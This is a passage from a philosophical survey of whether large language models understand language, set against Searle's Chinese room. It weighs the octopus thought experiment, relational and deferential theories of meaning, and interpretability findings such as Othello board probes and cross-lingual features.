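They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus sends back something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say such things. Then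 a bear attacks A. She asks how to defend herself with some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to say.

Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, treats the octopus story and Bender's later library story as reformulations of the Chinese room. In the library story, which closely resembles Harnad's Chinese dictionary, someone tries to learn Thai from Thai books alone in the National Library of Thailand. The octopus story differs from Searle's because the octopus is expected to give itself away eventually, whereas Searle supposes that the answers are perfect and says there is still no understanding.

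That prediction has not held up well for language models, since current chatbots readily give advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can answer that their octopus had only two people's messages, while a language model learns from the writing of millions of people, many of whom have written about bears. This is a fair explanation, but it means a system can get from text much of the practical knowledge that the story suggests must come from the world. Without the octopus's failure as evidence, the argument depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which supporters of language models can question.

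Some linguists doubt that language models have syntax. According to Gvoždiak, Andrea Moro and colleagues object that the models don't distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones, whose rules depend on word order alone in ways no natural language's rules do. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a relatively small model, on impossible languages, and it did significantly worse on them than on English. In any case, Searle means something different by syntax. A network that got every rule of grammar wrong would still be purely syntactic in his sense, because it would be following formal rules.

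### Meaning from other words

The most direct reply to Bender and Koller is that meaning lies partly in relations among words. Gvoždiak cites Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's 2022 paper, *Meaning without reference in large language models*, as an example of this approach. They point out that people use words such as "justice" or "postman" correctly largely because they know how these ideas connect with others. A postman is someone who delivers post, and he can't be identified by his appearance when he is out of uniform.

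Wright illustrates the idea with a map of animals. He gives each animal a score for deadliness and a score for speed: (8, 3) for a rattlesnake, (5, 2) for a scorpion and (10, 10) for a tiger. The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, and in his view the position of "tiger" captures much of what a person would say if asked what a tiger is. He concludes that Searle's claim that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics" was arguably true of the programs of 1980 but is false of language models.

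However, Wright labelled the axes himself, and as with Rapaport's small network, other labels would fit. The same pairs could describe three cars by price and speed. Even if a richer map ruled out such readings, it could match the world closely without being *about* the world. If the map resembles the animals, the animals also resemble the map, but nobody thinks they are about it. Kim accepts this limit and gives the example of a thermostat, which tracks temperature without understanding heat.

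Wright answers the worry about reference by pointing out that many models now handle images as well as text. You can point a phone at an apple and ask what it is, and the model will identify it and suggest some desserts. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe systems that go further. Ordinary code, which they call a harness, repeatedly calls the model, carries out actions such as running programs or searching the web, and feeds back the results. The argument that such a system is no longer shut in a room with only text repeats the robot reply, and Searle's operator can process an image as one more string of digits.

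### Borrowed reference

A second reply is that a language model's words refer to things because *our* words do. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the difference. Kim reports that in 2025 the philosopher Emma Borg defended a similar view of language models, arguing that their outputs have genuine meaning through "semantic deference" because they belong to an existing practice of using words. Gvoždiak describes Reto Gubelmann's related view that meaning comes from a community's norms for using words. These norms leave traces in the training text, and a model can learn them.

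This is convincing as an account of the outputs, but it doesn't show that the model understands them. If a model prints "Paris is the capital of France", the sentence is about Paris and is true. The same holds for a photocopy of the sentence, although a photocopier doesn't understand anything. Borg distinguishes this kind of meaning from original intentionality, so her view is compatible with Searle's. Putnam also knew that an elm was a tree, and had seen trees, so his case doesn't show that someone could rely on other people for the meanings of *all* their words.

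Dretske's view that a state can get its function, and so its content, from learning might strengthen the case that language models understand. Training a language model is this kind of learning, since it keeps the changes to the weights that lead to better results. But in the first stage of training, a better result is only a better prediction of the next token. On Dretske's theory, a state that helps with this prediction may have the function of tracking the *word* "kiwi" rather than the bird.

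Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that later training on human ratings could give a model states that are about things in the world, because raters often prefer an answer for being true. But Schüle thinks such training mostly controls the output and leaves the model's semantic abilities unchanged, and he points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, two models that give the same answer about kiwis might differ in whether they have states about kiwis, like the robot that learned to recognise the birds and that robot's copy.

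### Looking inside trained networks

These theories differ over what a model's internal states mean, but researchers can study how the states are organised without settling that question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To trace how it reached the answer, they built an approximation of the network that is easier to interpret, made of units called features. Each feature tends to become active for a recognisable kind of text.

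The researchers found that largely the same features handled "small" and "opposite" in all three languages and led to a feature for "large". Other features, specific to each language, helped to produce "big", "grand" or "大". When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym", the model gave a word meaning "small" in the appropriate language. The share of features common to different languages was more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

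This rules out separate phrasebooks for English and Chinese inside the model. It also makes Cole's argument about the Chinese and Korean speakers harder to apply to Claude, whose answers in different languages evidently draw on much of the same information. But a follower of Searle can accept all of this. If the operator worked through the French and the Chinese questions, he might notice similar numbers in the middle of both calculations. He would have found a third symbol that links the other two, but he still wouldn't know that any of them had to do with size.

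Kim describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, such as "D3, C5", with no description of the board. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the best probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. When the researchers changed that activity to flip a disc, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

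The model kept track of a board and used it to predict moves. Turing's chess operator could have done the same by keeping a table of 64 symbols up to date, without knowing that he was playing a game. Searle's followers can therefore easily accept the finding, but it is harder to accept for anyone who says that such models only repeat surface patterns in their training data.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) looked for a map of the world in Llama-2 models, which had learned only from text. They fed in the names of places and tried to calculate each place's latitude and longitude as a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. In the largest model, these sums accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in location for places around the world. Searle could point out that an atlas contains more accurate coordinates and understands nothing. Unlike an atlas, the model developed its own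 map, and Kim reports that intervening on the relevant neurons had systematic effects.

In another study that Kim discusses, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the method that a small network had learned for modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 7 is 4, which you can find by turning a hand nine-twelfths of the way round and then another seven-twelfths. The network did something similar with numbers up to 112, using sines and cosines to combine turns around several circles. Nobody had programmed this method, and it was not in the training examples, so finding it was a discovery about what training can produce. But the method is still an algorithm, and Searle's argument is about algorithms.

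#### Whether different models converge

Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) used captioned photographs to compare separate vision and language models. For each photograph, they listed the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it, and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. If four of the ten photographs had their captions on the second list, the score was 0.4. The researchers found that scores rose as language models improved, and suggested that models of different kinds are approaching a shared representation of reality. The highest scores were only about 0.16, and the researchers left open whether this was a strong match.

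Kim adds that in 2025 Edamadaka and colleagues found a similar convergence among scientific models trained on small molecules, inorganic materials and proteins. But in 2026 Gröger and colleagues showed that the size of the networks can inflate some of the usual measures of similarity. After they corrected for this, much of the overall similarity disappeared, but the models' lists of near neighbours remained similar. If "tiger" is close to "lion" in one model, it tends to be close to "lion" in another, even if the two models arrange the rest of the vocabulary differently.

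According to Kim, the best explanation is that the structure of the world constrains these models, since it is the only thing their training has in common. This is slightly too strong, because people chose the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models may partly share a human way of sorting things. Either way, the finding counts against the idea that a model's internal code is arbitrary. But it doesn't show that the code means anything to the model, just as similar coastlines drawn by two students copying the same map don't show that either student knows which country it is.

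#### Reports about internal states

A model's statements about its own understanding are not evidence either way. Its training text is full of people saying they understand, and later training may teach it to claim or deny understanding. In a more controlled test, Lindsey recorded the internal pattern for a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The best models named the concept in about a fifth of the trials. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) calls this a limited and highly unreliable form of self-monitoring.

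Kim uses evidence of this kind to question the assumption that the system in the room has no access to its own processing. The evidence is good support for the claim that some of a model's reports depend on its internal states. But a fuel gauge's reading also depends on how much fuel is in the tank, and Searle could add a rule to the ledger requiring the operator to write a certain symbol whenever a certain pattern appeared.

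### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, distinguishes two responses to a model that passes the Turing test. Some people infer that it shows signs of thinking, while others, like Searle, say a model can pass without being intelligent. In *We Are All Living in Searle’s Chinese Room*, Mishra (2025) says he once found the optimism of Douglas Hofstadter, one of Searle's early critics, compelling, but now thinks Searle may have been right. He describes language models as Chinese rooms "made manifest" that manipulate tokens without understanding. Mishra states Searle's view clearly but does not offer a new argument for it.

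Wright calls Searle's original argument "dead". He proposes that a system understands to the extent that it uses information-processing structures comparable to those critical to understanding in the human brain. By this standard, language models have some elements of understanding and lack others. He mentions a model that correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. He says that if understanding requires the experience of understanding, we may never know whether a machine understands.

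Wright's proposal is a reasonable way to turn the question into one that researchers can investigate. But it assumes that the pattern of processing is what matters, which Searle denied. Wright also says that neither the man nor his manuals contain a map of meaning. That may be true of the rules Searle had in mind, but if the manual is a language model's weights, it does contain such a map. Searle and his critics would then still disagree about whether the system as a whole can read the map even though the man can't.

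Kim would replace the question of whether a system understands with three separate questions: how well its internal states capture the structure of the world, how much access it has to those states, and whether it has experiences. On this account, Searle's operator has experiences but captures almost nothing of the structure of Chinese, while a language model captures a lot of structure and may have no experiences. This explains why people can agree about all the experiments and still disagree about understanding. But someone who thinks understanding requires experience will deny that Kim's first two questions are about understanding.

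Fenoglio thinks meaning depends on a social practice in which people make claims, give reasons for them and answer for the consequences, so he considers it a mistake to ask what is inside the machine. If a chatbot tells you that a mushroom is safe and you get ill, you or the company may be to blame, but the chatbot has made no commitment that it could break. Only people decide whether its output counts as correct, and he says that more capable models won't change this. He holds that no behaviour could show that a system takes part in the practice, because taking part depends on one's position in it, not on what one can do.

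This seems right about responsibility but less convincing about understanding. A toddler who follows a story about a bear understands it, though she isn't yet answerable for many claims. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the position they now lack. If they did, a model might acquire it through a change in the law, without any change in its weights, and it would be odd if that made the model understand Chinese.

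David Weinberger, a philosopher and researcher at Harvard, thinks the missing element is a living body. According to CafeF's *Biết suy luận lẫn ghi nhớ, vì sao AI có thể không*, a Vietnamese news report on an extract from his 2026 book *Beautiful Particulars*, he starts from the Chinese room but thinks Searle never explained where our own meaning comes from. He draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that we encounter things in light of our plans. An empty jam jar can be a cup when we have no glasses, or a vase when we have flowers. We have plans because our lives are at risk, and Weinberger adds that this is because we have bodies, which have to care about what happens to them. Kiến Thức's *Vì sao AI thông minh nhưng có thể không có ý thức?* reports his point that a chatbot can describe hunger without ever having to look for food.

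Weinberger's conclusion is about consciousness, and he regards the idea of a conscious language model as senseless rather than merely unsupported. His account helps to explain why anything matters to us, but it is harder to apply to everything we understand. Someone can follow a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers without needing a prime number for anything, and she might understand it equally well if she didn't care whether it was true. Weinberger could say that she can do this only because she first learned to count things she cared about, such as biscuits. He would then have to explain why a mind must start this way, and why the writing of millions of people who did care about what they counted is no substitute.
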